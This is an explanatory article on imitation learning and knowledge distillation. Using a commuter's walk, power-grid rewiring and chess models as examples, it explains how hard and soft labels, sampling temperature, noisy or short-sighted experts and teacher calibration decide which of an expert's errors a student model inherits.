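# Imitation learning from an imperfect expert: hard labels, soft labels and the errors a student inherits

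## What are hard and soft labels, and in what ways can an expert be imperfect?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the student, learns to make decisions from records of an expert's decisions. Engineers use it for robots, driving and language models, often because collecting examples of good behaviour is easier than writing a formula for it. The expert is whoever or whatever supplies the decisions, and need not be skilled. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, count human decision makers, rules of thumb and optimisation programs as experts. In language modelling, the expert is usually another model.

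An expert's decisions can be recorded as hard or soft labels. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) illustrates the difference with a car at a crossroads. A hard label gives only the expert's choice, "turn right", while a soft label gives probabilities, "80% right, 20% left". The survey calls learning from hard labels imitation learning and learning from soft labels knowledge distillation. Knowledge distillation goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small neural networks on the output probabilities of large ones. Papers on distillation call the expert a "teacher". The two categories overlap, since a robot or a grid controller can also learn from soft labels.

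Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also address a common confusion about how a student that merely mimics an expert could outperform the expert. They answer that the student generally isn't designed to. A faithful copy includes the expert's mistakes, and how many carry over depends on the kind of label and the kind of mistake.

### A walk to work

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) studies human error using the example of a person who walks to work each day by route A, B or C, of which B is the shortest.

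The state is whatever the choice may depend on, here the walker's location, the time and the weather. The action is the route the walker takes. The reward is a number that measures how well the action turned out, here higher for a shorter walk. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state, so "always B" is a policy, and so is "B nine days in ten, otherwise A". The horizon is the number of decisions in one run of the task. It is 1 if the walker chooses a whole route at the front door, and 12 if the walker chooses again at each of twelve street corners.

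Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, write the expected total reward of a policy π over a horizon H as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r(s_1,a_1)+r(s_2,a_2)+\dots+r(s_H,a_H)\,\big]$$

where each pair s, a is the state and action at one decision, numbered from 1 to H, r is the reward, and the expectation averages over runs in which π makes the choices. An expert is imperfect if some other policy has a higher J.

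The simplest way to copy the walker is behaviour cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats it as ordinary supervised learning: collect the expert's states and actions, pick a model, pick a loss function, fit the one to the other. For a student that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions,

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{i}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

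where θ stands for the student's adjustable parameters. The loss is small when the student gives high probability to what the expert did.

That formula contains no reward. If the walker takes route A every day, a student that does the same has a perfect loss, and nothing in the data shows that B is shorter. The sum also covers only states the expert visited, so a student that takes one wrong turn may end up on a street that appears nowhere in the records. This problem is called distribution shift, and it gets worse as the horizon grows.

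### Three power-grid actions

As a second example, suppose a program monitors an electricity network in which one line is close to its capacity. The program can relieve the line by rewiring a substation so that power flows along other paths. Three rewirings are feasible, and in a simulation of the next few minutes they leave the busiest line at 88%, 89% and 98% of capacity. These loads are invented, but the scoring rule and the temperature used below come from *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025). Each rewiring's score is one minus the busiest line's load, which gives 0.12, 0.11 and 0.02.

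Scores are not yet probabilities. The standard conversion is the softmax with temperature T:

$$p(a)=\frac{\exp(s_a/T)}{\sum_{b}\exp(s_b/T)}$$

Here s is the score of an action (not a state), and the sum runs over all feasible actions. At T = 0.01 the exponents are 12, 11 and 2, and the soft label is about 0.731, 0.269 and 0.00003.

What the temperature does is easiest to see in the ratio of two probabilities, which equals exp((s_a − s_b)/T). At T = 0.01, a gap of one percentage point of line load multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. A gap of ten points multiplies them by about 22,000. So the label treats the first two actions as near neighbours and all but discards the third. Other temperatures give quite different labels from the same three scores:

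| Temperature | Action at 88% load | Action at 89% load | Action at 98% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.440 | 0.398 | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0.345 | 0.342 | 0.313 |

Raising the temperature flattens the label but doesn't change the order of the actions, so the action with the highest score has the highest probability in every row.

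Whether a temperature counts as high depends on how far apart the scores are. Hinton and colleagues worked with image classifiers whose raw outputs (logits) are so far apart that at T = 1 nearly all the probability falls on one class. They raised the temperature as high as 20 to get a usefully soft label, used the same temperature in the student during training, and set the student back to 1 afterwards. The grid scores are all within 0.1 of each other, so at T = 1 the probabilities would be nearly equal and the label would lose almost all the information from the simulation.

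### Three labels for one state

From the same moment on the grid one can now write down three different training targets.

The chosen-action label is 1 for the action the expert ranks first and 0 for the others, or (1, 0, 0). The soft label is the whole distribution, (0.731, 0.269, 0.00003). A sampled label is one action drawn at random from that distribution, so it is (1, 0, 0) about 73% of the time, (0, 1, 0) about 27% of the time, and (0, 0, 1) roughly once in 30,000 draws.

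Chosen-action labels and sampled labels are both hard, and the literature often calls both simply "hard labels", which causes confusion. In the crossroads example, the hard label is the expert's decision. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a token (a word or piece of a word) sampled from the expert model's distribution. The two kinds of hard label train a student towards different behaviour, as the loss functions show.

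Cross-entropy measures how badly the student's distribution q fits a target p:

$$H(p,q)=-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$$

With a chosen-action label only one term survives, minus the log of the student's probability for that action, and this is the behaviour-cloning loss again. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is a close relative:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}=H(p,q)-H(p)$$

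The last term, H(p), is the entropy of the label, which measures how spread out the label is. The student can't change it, so minimising cross-entropy and minimising KL divergence lead to the same student. The order of p and q matters. When the expert's distribution comes first, as here, the divergence is called forward KL.

Suppose an untrained student gives the three rewirings probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Its cross-entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.693 against the chosen-action label and 0.753 against the soft label. These values aren't directly comparable, because the lowest possible cross-entropy is zero for the chosen-action label and 0.583, the label's entropy, for the soft label. Subtracting these minimums gives the KL divergence, which is 0.693 for the chosen-action label and about 0.17 for the soft label. By this measure, the student is already much closer to the soft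 label.

For each action, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit is q(a) − p(a), and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. The chosen-action label gives gradients of −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so training raises the first action's logit and lowers the second's by almost as much. The soft label gives about −0.23, 0.13 and 0.10. Training on the soft label stops changing the student once its probabilities for the first two actions reach 0.731 and 0.269. Training on the chosen-action label keeps raising the first action's probability until it reaches 1 or something else stops it, such as a limit on training time or a conflicting label in a similar state.

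Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that a sampled label, averaged over the draws, has exactly the same loss and gradient as the soft label. Sampling adds noise to the gradient, and the extra variance is one minus the sum of the squared label probabilities. This is about 0.39 for the grid label and zero for any label that puts everything on one action. With enough sampled labels, the student's probabilities therefore approach 0.731 and 0.269, which no number of chosen-action labels can achieve. Wang and colleagues caution that the equivalence holds for unlimited data, and that with finite data and a small student the two kinds of training can still give different results.

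### Leaving out what the rules forbid

All these sums run over feasible actions, which change from state to state. For example, a walker cannot take a closed street. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, mention the video game Dota 2, where the full list has 1,837,080 actions and a player can buy an item only with enough gold. A neural network has one output for every action on the full list, so the impossible ones have to be removed.

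Programs usually exclude infeasible actions with a mask, which replaces their logits with a huge negative number before the softmax. Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions, each with logit 1.0 and so probability 0.25. If the third action is infeasible, replacing its logit with −100,000,000 changes the probabilities to 0.33, 0.33, 0.00 and 0.33. The gradient for the masked action also drops to zero, so training doesn't adjust that output.

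On the grid, suppose a fault rules out the first rewiring. The mask leaves scores of 0.11 and 0.02, and at T = 0.01 the label becomes about 0.9999 for the second action and 0.0001 for the third. The student's outputs need the same mask, or the student will assign probability to actions it can never take. A mask removes only impossible actions. Loading a line to 98% is a poor choice but feasible, so it stays in the label, with a probability of 0.00003 when there is no fault.

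### Where soft labels come from

The number 0.269 can mean several things, depending on who or what produced it.

A soft label may be the expert's own action probabilities. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one, and these can serve directly as the label. They show how the expert generalises, including which wrong answers it treats as more likely. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a network may confidently classify two images as a 2, but give one image a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and the other image the reverse. Obtaining these probabilities requires access to the model's internals. If the expert is a commercial system that returns only text, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the soft label becomes a hard label on whichever token the system sampled.

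The number may also come from a simulation or a search that scores each action, as in the grid example. There, the 0.269 for the second rewiring is calculated from a one-point difference in line load and a chosen temperature, not measured as the frequency of any event. The expert always takes the top-scoring action, so its own action probabilities in that state are 1, 0 and 0. The 0.269 carries information about the consequences of actions the expert did not take, which a record of its behaviour would not contain, however long it was.

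The third source is a crowd. If seven out of ten grid operators chose the first rewiring and three the second, the pooled label would be 0.7, 0.3 and 0, nearly the same as the simulated one, but it would measure disagreement between people. The best-known collections of such labels are for classification, not control. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) uses CIFAR-10H, which has a mean of 51 human annotations for each of 10,000 small photographs, and ChaosNLI, which has 100 human judgments on each of its language puzzles. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh read such distributions as a measure of how ambiguous the case is, not how confident a model is.

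A soft label from a model cannot simply stand in for one from people. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 people re-label two sets of digit images, with about six people per image. One set was ordinary handwriting, and the other was synthetic, deliberately ambiguous digits whose original labels came from a trained network. The leading label changed for about 3% of the handwritten images and about 33% of the synthetic ones. The synthetic images were built to be hard, so the rate would probably be much lower on everyday material.

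### Slips, habits and short sight

Experts go wrong in different ways, and the differences matter at least as much as the format of the label.

A random slip varies from one occasion to the next in the same kind of state. The walker normally takes B, but on a distracted morning turns off towards A. Sriraman and colleagues model such an expert as a mixture:

$$\pi^*_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*+\eta\,\nu$$

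With probability 1 − η the expert follows a clean policy π*, and with probability η it takes an action from a noise distribution ν. If the clean policy always picks the first of the three rewirings, η is 0.1 and ν is uniform, the expert picks the first about 93% of the time and each of the others about 3%. This model is meant to cover cases such as typos in human text and large models whose training stopped before convergence.

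In an older model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with its total reward, so mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. This is the softmax with the reward in place of the score, and one over the temperature is called the "degree of rationality".

A systematic error recurs whenever the same kind of state comes up. In Laidlaw and Dragan's example, a walker takes the longer route A four days in a row. Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B for day five with high confidence, because it treats each day's error as independent, but anyone who had watched the walker would expect A. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that people repeat their choices because of bias, muscle memory or limited mental computing power. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a study of investors, also distinguishes random errors from systematic deviations.

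Identifying which kind of error a choice is takes records of repeated visits to the same kind of state, and even those can mislead. A walker who takes A only when it rains will look erratic in a log that leaves out the weather. Variation is also not always error. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of demonstrators who pick up a cup by the handle or by the rim, both of which work. Pooling several people's choices dilutes the habits that differ between them, but not the habits they all share.

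A short-sighted expert makes systematic errors because it scores only the next step. Gawas and colleagues call an expert that weighs only immediate costs a myopic expert, and note that it is fast and simple but often poor over the long run. The grid expert is myopic in this sense. Suppose the first rewiring, the one at 88%, leaves the substation in a layout that overloads a line when demand rises an hour later, while the second would have held. The simulation was right about the next few minutes, but the expert will make the same wrong choice every time that situation returns. The chosen-action label puts all its weight on the mistake, while the soft label puts 0.731 on it and 0.269 on the better action. A student that matches either label perfectly and then makes the greedy choice, the action with the highest probability, repeats the error. Raising the temperature does not help, since the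 order of the scores stays the same. Changing the order would require different scores, such as action values, which include later rewards.

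## When does a student trained on chosen actions copy the expert's errors?

Suppose the walker leaves home 1,000 times in the same conditions, taking the short route B on 600 days and the longer route A on the other 400. A student that gives B a probability of q has an average log loss of

$$-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it equals 0.673. A student that gave B a probability of 0.99 would have a shorter walk on most days, but its loss would be 1.848, nearly three times as high, because log loss measures agreement with the expert, not the length of the walk.

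The same holds for any number of actions, since the KL divergence between labels and student is zero only when the two distributions are equal. With ample data and a flexible enough network, a student trained on sampled labels therefore learns the expert's action probabilities, including its mistakes. More data doesn't correct those mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning on a noisy expert's records guarantees closeness only to the noisy expert, not to the expert's policy without the noise.

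Training on chosen actions instead pushes the student's probability for the expert's top action towards 1, whether or not that action is right. A student of the short-sighted grid expert therefore learns to give the 88% rewiring a probability near 1 even where it is the wrong choice, and nothing in the labels distinguishes this mistake from a correct decision.

A log of a person's behaviour is usually a set of sampled labels, even though each entry names one action. It records what the person did, including slips, rather than what they would have ranked first on reflection. A language model or a search program can report its top-ranked action directly, which keeps occasional unlucky draws out of the labels.

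### When the greedy choice removes a slip

The noisy-expert mixture from the previous section, in which the expert draws from a noise distribution ν with probability η, makes it possible to work out when a student can recover from slips. Assume that there is one clean action a* per state, and that ν gives no action a probability above ρ. Then the expert's probabilities satisfy

$$\pi^*_\eta(a^*\mid s)\ \ge\ 1-\eta,\qquad \pi^*_\eta(a\mid s)\ \le\ \eta\rho\quad\text{for every other action } a$$

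The first bound holds because noise can only add to the clean action's share. The second holds because a wrong action gets its whole share from noise. A student that has converged to these probabilities and makes the greedy choice picks the clean action whenever 1 − η is greater than ηρ, which rearranges to

$$\eta(1+\rho)<1$$

Sriraman and colleagues use the same two bounds to analyse an algorithm that queries the expert during training. The greedy result for a fully converged student follows directly from these bounds.

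The student can tolerate more noise when the expert's slips are spread more widely across wrong actions. If every slip lands on the same wrong action, as when a typist's slips always hit the same neighbouring key, ρ is 1 and the slip rate η must be below 0.5. If no wrong action gets more than a third of the slips, η can be anything below 0.75, and if none gets more than a hundredth, anything below about 0.99.

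The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When noise is uniform over all the actions, the clean action also gets an equal share of it, so it remains the most probable action for any η below 1. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that a student trained on a single expert with uniform random errors outperforms that expert if the student's sampling temperature is low enough. This temperature applies to the student's output when it acts, unlike the label temperature in the grid example. When it is near zero, the student effectively makes the greedy choice.

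The noisy grid expert from the previous section picks the clean action about 93% of the time. A converged student errs as often as the expert, about once in 15 decisions, if it samples from its probabilities. The same student, with the same weights, makes no errors if it always takes its most probable action.

### How many labels it takes

In a finite data set, a state may have only a few labels, and most of them can be wrong by chance. Suppose a state has two possible actions and the expert picks the right one 60% of the time, independently on each occasion. The middle column shows approximately how often a student that follows the majority of the labels for that state is wrong. The last column gives the same figure for an expert who is right only 40% of the time.

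| Labels for the state | Majority wrong, expert right 60% of the time | Majority wrong, expert right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |

With five labels, the majority is wrong if at most two are right, which happens with probability 0.4⁵ + 5(0.6)(0.4)⁴ + 10(0.6)²(0.4)³, or about 0.32. The error rate falls slowly as labels are added because 60% is close to an even split. A student that memorises a single label per state copies every error in those labels, unless the network averages over similar states.

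The last column shows the opposite effect. When the expert chooses the wrong action more often than the right one, extra labels make the majority more likely to be wrong. A greedy student with unlimited data would err every time, which is worse than its expert, who is right on two days in five.

### Variation that isn't a mistake

Greedy choice removes minority actions whether or not they are errors. *SpinGPT* (2025), a language-model approach to poker, explains that strong players deliberately vary their actions to stay unpredictable. For example, they might raise with a given hand 70% of the time and call 30% of the time in the same situation. A greedy student would always raise, and an attentive opponent could exploit that.

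It may be impossible to tell from records alone whether an expert's actions vary because of slips or deliberate choices. Sriraman and colleagues construct pairs of experts that are indistinguishable however much data is collected. On the grid, one such pair would be an expert who always intends the first rewiring but slips 10% of the time, and an expert who slips 5% of the time and deliberately randomises on about 5% of the remaining occasions. If slips and deliberate choices are spread over the actions in the same way, the two experts produce identical records. Treating the most common action as the intended one therefore assumes that the variation comes from slips, which is more plausible in arithmetic than in poker, where players may randomise deliberately.

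### Voting among several experts

Training sets often pool many people's decisions. Zhang and colleagues define "transcendence" as a student earning more reward than the best of the experts who produced its data. They first show that sampling at the original temperature can't achieve this if every expert is equally likely to label every state. The student converges to the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's.

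Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. Suppose two experts choose among three actions, and only the second action is right. The first expert gives the actions probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 0.45 and 0.55. The averages are 0.275, 0.45 and 0.275, so a greedy student picks the right action even though each expert's most probable action is wrong.

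This example depends on sampled labels. With chosen-action labels, half the labels would be the first action, half would be the third, and the right action would never appear. Recording only the top choice removes an expert's occasional slips, but it also discards the second-best options the experts agree on.

A related proof by Zhang and colleagues covers specialists. Suppose ten experts each play perfectly in their own tenth of the states and choose at random among 20 moves everywhere else. In any state, the right move has an average probability of 0.145 and each wrong move has 0.045. The greedy student is therefore always right, even though each expert is right only 14.5% of the time. The result requires the experts to choose at random outside their speciality. If the other nine experts had all learned the same bad move in some state, the student would choose that move.

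### A chess model that outplayed its sources

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games that people played on the chess website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters, small by current standards, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Each model's training games came only from players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The input did not include the board position, the rules or the players' ratings.

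The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, at three of its weaker settings. They had first rated those settings on Lichess in games against bots that imitate human players. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper puts the first at about 1450. Even the lower figure is a large lead over the best players in that model's training data, since a player rated 450 points above an opponent is expected to score roughly 93% on the standard rating scale. At high temperatures the models didn't exceed their caps.

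For the model capped at 1000, the researchers also compared moves at different temperatures in positions from 100 of its games, using Stockfish's evaluation:

| Sampling temperature | Average chance of winning | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain of about two percentage points recurs over some 38 moves a game. It is uneven, with most positions changing little and a few changing by more than five points. That fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, each in a different place. Voting made the model better than its sources, but it was still a modest player. Even at the lowest temperature, it disagreed with Stockfish's first choice on about 70% of its moves.

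Some of the difference between temperatures may come from illegal moves rather than human errors. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, and a model that plays without seeing the board makes illegal moves that its human sources never made. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which trained chess language models on the games of individual grandmasters, found that blocking illegal moves raised their scores against Stockfish's lowest level by 11 to 15 percentage points. Lower temperature could help a model avoid unlikely illegal moves, or hurt it by making it repeat the same illegal move five times.

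### Does the crowd have to be diverse?

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. If so, the errors that better players still make come from gaps in understanding that they share, and a vote among them can't correct those errors.

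As evidence, they measured how widely players' moves varied in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. The entropy of the moves, scaled by the number of legal options, was highest in the data capped at 1000 and lowest in the data capped at 1500. This agrees with the explanation but tests it only weakly, because there are only three data sets, the players' strength changes along with their diversity, and most positions after about move 16 are unique, so they weren't measured. Also, all the models that improved ended up near 1500, which might be the limit for a small network playing without seeing the board, whatever data it is trained on.

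The better-controlled evidence comes from a toy problem. Five simulated experts sort random points into ten classes, each using a slightly distorted version of the correct rule. A student trained on their pooled labels outperforms the best expert when the distortions are large and the temperature is low. Each expert's distortion is fixed, so its errors are systematic, but a vote among the experts works because their distortions differ.

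*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, makes the same point on a larger scale. The team invented a web of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each had a fixed set of right and wrong beliefs about those facts. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on ten million paragraphs written from the experts' beliefs. With 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, the student answered over 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but its accuracy stayed close to 20% at a temperature of 1.

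That result is less surprising given the noise condition. If the experts are wrong 80% of the time, the right answer is still the most common one as long as each wrong answer accounts for less than a quarter of the errors. Here the errors were independent random substitutions, spread over many other names of the same type. Real misconceptions tend to cluster, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge.

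Their remedy for shared misconceptions relies on experts writing mostly about what they know. A lawyer writes more about law than a cryptographer does, so the better-informed expert supplies more of the labels on each subject. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on their own subject and 50% on the other's, and each writes 90% of the text on their own subject. A student that samples from the pooled text is right 86% of the time, against 70% for either expert across both subjects. It can beat both experts without a low temperature because they are no longer equally likely to label every state. In simulations where each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the student approached perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

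Abreu and colleagues also asked the student questions that required combining two facts known to different experts. The student answered 34% of these correctly, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simple guessing strategy scored 20%. The experts in that experiment made no false statements, so the gain came from combining their knowledge, not from removing errors.

### Blunders that most weak players make

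Chess also has positions where the vote favours a bad move. Maia-2 is a transformer that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a million positions in which Maia-2's top prediction is a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ratings. A blunder here is a move that cuts the player's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points compared with the best move. Greedy choice at the lowest rating would play the blunder in every one of these positions. The researchers selected the positions for this pattern, so the number doesn't indicate how common such blunders are, but it does show that they aren't confined to a few famous traps.

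Even when Maia-2 imitates a weak player, its internal activity contains the information needed for a better move. Jiao and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from that activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating of the player being imitated. The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, separately for each of 71 concepts, with the best move as the label. On new positions, the network's accuracy at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2 had predicted blunders because it was trained to predict weak players' moves, and correcting them required different labels.

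### Where the claim holds

A student trained on hard labels copies an error when that error is the most common label in its state. Changing the sampling temperature won't rank a better action first, and more records of the same behaviour only make the student more confident in the error. The student also copies scattered slips if it samples at its original temperature, or if it has too few labels for the correct action to outnumber them. It doesn't copy scattered slips if it acts greedily after training on plenty of data, or if the labels come from the expert's ranking and don't include the slips.

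An expert's overall accuracy doesn't determine whether a student will copy its errors. Suppose two grid operators are both right 93% of the time. The first makes random mistakes in every kind of state, and a greedy student with enough data could learn to be right every time. The second is always right in 93% of states and makes the same wrong choice every time in each of the others. A student that copies the second operator perfectly will be right 93% of the time, however many years of records it trains on.

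## What does a soft label tell the student that a chosen action does not?

A soft label teaches the student the same probabilities as sampled hard labels would, but with less noise. When it replaces a chosen-action label, it also tells the student how close the other actions came to being chosen.

### The same target with less noise

Suppose the walker takes the short route, B, on 60% of dry days and 90% of wet days, and half of all days are dry. A student gives B a probability of 0.8 whatever the weather. Its log loss is 0.223 on a day when the walker takes B and 1.609 on a day when the walker takes A.

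With sampled labels, the loss on any one day is one of those two numbers. With soft labels it is their weighted average, which comes to 0.778 on a dry day and 0.362 on a wet one. In the long run both kinds of label give the same average loss, 0.570, but the sampled labels scatter much more widely around it. The law of total variance splits that scatter into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell\mid s)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid s]\big)$$

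Here ℓ is the loss on one day and s is the state. The first part is the noise from drawing a single action in a given state, and the second is the variation in average loss between states. A soft label replaces the draw with its average, so the first part disappears. For the walker the two parts are 0.317 and 0.043, so the variance is 0.360 with sampled labels and 0.043 with soft labels. About eight days of sampled labels are therefore needed to measure the student's loss as precisely as one day of soft labels.

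Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Why distillation helps*, prove the general version. They define the "Bayes-distilled risk" as the student's average loss when every case comes with its true label probabilities p*:

$$\hat R_*(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p^*(x_n)^\top \ell(f(x_n))$$

In this formula f is the student, N is the number of cases, and ℓ(f(x)) lists the student's loss under each possible label. The variance of this average is never higher than with one sampled label per case. The variances are equal only if the student's loss is the same for every label that could occur, so soft labels gain nothing in states where the expert always chooses the same action. Lower variance helps because training favours the student with the lowest loss on the sample, and noise can give a worse student the lowest loss.

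Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, tested this on a two-class toy problem with known probabilities, running it 100 times at each training set size. When there were few examples, students trained on the true probabilities were noticeably more accurate than those trained on hard labels. The advantage shrank as the training set grew towards 500 examples.

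It is less clear whether soft labels produce a better student or only speed up its training. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that they only speed it up. They prove that for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, training on the expert's predictions leads to the same student as training on ordinary labels. The expert's predictions reduce the noise during training, and the reduction is larger when the labels are more random. They then sorted web text by how unpredictable its words were, measured by the entropy of a GPT-2 model's predictions, and trained smaller GPT-2 students on each portion. Students with soft labels reached a given loss in fewer steps on every portion, and the reduction was largest on the least predictable text.

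The two accounts are compatible because they assume different experts. In Xie and colleagues' analysis of a fixed data set, the expert learns from the same records as the student, so its probabilities contain no outside information. Menon and colleagues assume an ideal expert that knows the true probabilities, which no finite set of records reveals. An expert trained on far more data than the student has would fall between these two.

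Neither account involves correcting the expert. If the goal is to imitate a language model and the label is that model's own token probabilities, the label is exact, and the student learns to match the model faster, including its mistakes.

### When the expert's probabilities are wrong

Often the aim is to predict something other than the expert's behaviour, such as the right answer. The expert's probabilities are then only estimates, and their errors bias the student's training. Menon and colleagues bound the damage:

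$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R-R)^2\big]\le \frac{1}{N}\mathrm{Var}\big[p^t(x)^\top\ell(f(x))\big]+C\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|p^t(x)-p^*(x)\|_2\big)^2$$

R is the student's true average loss, R̃ is the loss measured with the expert's probabilities pᵗ, and C is a constant. The variance term shrinks as the number of cases N grows. The other term measures how far the expert's probabilities are from the true ones, and labeling more cases does not change it.

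Suppose the walker's soft labels come from a model that gives B a 70% probability on dry days, when the true probability is 60%, but is right about wet days. The measured loss is then too low by 0.069 on average. Over N days, its expected squared error is 0.019/N + 0.0048, compared with 0.360/N for sampled labels. The flawed soft labels are therefore more accurate up to about 71 days. After that, sampled labels are more accurate, because averaging over more days reduces their noise but doesn't correct the model's mistake.

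Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, find a similar threshold in the gradient noise. Training on exact probabilities can settle on the best student, while training on single labels keeps fluctuating around it. If the expert's probabilities contain random errors of variance ν, the noise for an action of true probability P has a weight of ν/P², compared with 1/P for single labels. Soft labels are therefore less noisy for that action when ν is below P.

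This condition is easy to satisfy for likely actions and hard for rare ones. Typical errors can be about 0.5 for an action with a probability of 0.27, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the errors average to zero, so it doesn't cover systematic errors.

*Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (Dao, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) analyses two causes of bad probabilities in an expert's labels. An underfitted expert is too simple or has trained too little, and the student inherits its inaccuracy. An overfitted expert may do well on new cases but has partly memorised its own training data. If it labels that same data for the student, the labels don't reflect how it would judge unfamiliar cases.

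One remedy for an expert that overfits is to split the data and have each part labelled by an expert trained on the other parts. If the expert underfits, the original labels can be used to correct the loss. These changes improved students by up to 4% on a standard ranking measure across five tabular data sets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they raised accuracy by up to 1.5% when the expert overfitted.

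### Calibration against accuracy

An expert is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. Accuracy depends only on the expert's top answer, so an accurate expert can still be badly calibrated, usually because it is overconfident. Bad calibration affects a student trained on soft labels, which learns from all the probabilities, but not a student trained only on the expert's chosen actions.

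Menon and colleagues trained image networks of 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and used each as the expert for an 8-layer student. Deeper experts were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer expert produced the most accurate student. A large size gap between expert and student might also explain this result, so the researchers repeated the test with students of 14 and 20 layers and found the same general pattern.

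They also ran a more controlled test on the toy problem, distorting the expert's probabilities without changing its top answers. At the extremes, the distortion turned a probability of 0.8 into about 0.97 or about 0.51. The expert's accuracy stayed the same, but the student did best with the undistorted probabilities.

Evidence from ordinary trained networks supports the same conclusion. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares 17 pretrained experts and finds that the student's accuracy correlates more strongly with the expert's calibration error than with the expert's accuracy. The experts presumably differed in other ways too, so calibration may not be the cause.

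Morad and colleagues changed the expert directly by applying a Laplace approximation to trained CIFAR-100 networks. This replaces a network's single set of weights with a distribution over weights and averages the predictions, which tends to improve calibration. Every expert lost 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, but the students improved in 11 of 12 pairings. The largest gain was 3.16 points, and two were below 0.1. Experts trained as Bayesian networks from the start improved the student in all 12 pairings, by up to 4.27 points, but they were also more accurate than the originals, so their results are weaker evidence about calibration. Averaging also flattens the labels, which might account for some of the gains. The researchers tried six combinations of temperature and loss weighting for each pairing, which reduces this concern without removing it.

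Menon and colleagues argue that an expert's probabilities should mainly reflect randomness in the case itself, not the expert's ignorance. An expert that assigns two routes 50% each because it knows nothing about them gives the student no useful information about either, even if those probabilities are well calibrated.

### How much of the uncertainty reaches the student

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that matching an expert's distribution transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration, and that a student can reproduce the expert's rankings while its own probabilities are unreliable.

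More of the uncertainty can disappear when the expert is a language model and the student gets only one sampled answer to each question. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained ten small students on a GPT-2 expert's answers to biomedical questions. The students' answers varied less than the expert's, plausibly because each question appeared with a single answer, which the student could memorise. The effect may not be robust, because in another of their experiments 20 students trained on identical answers varied slightly more than the expert.

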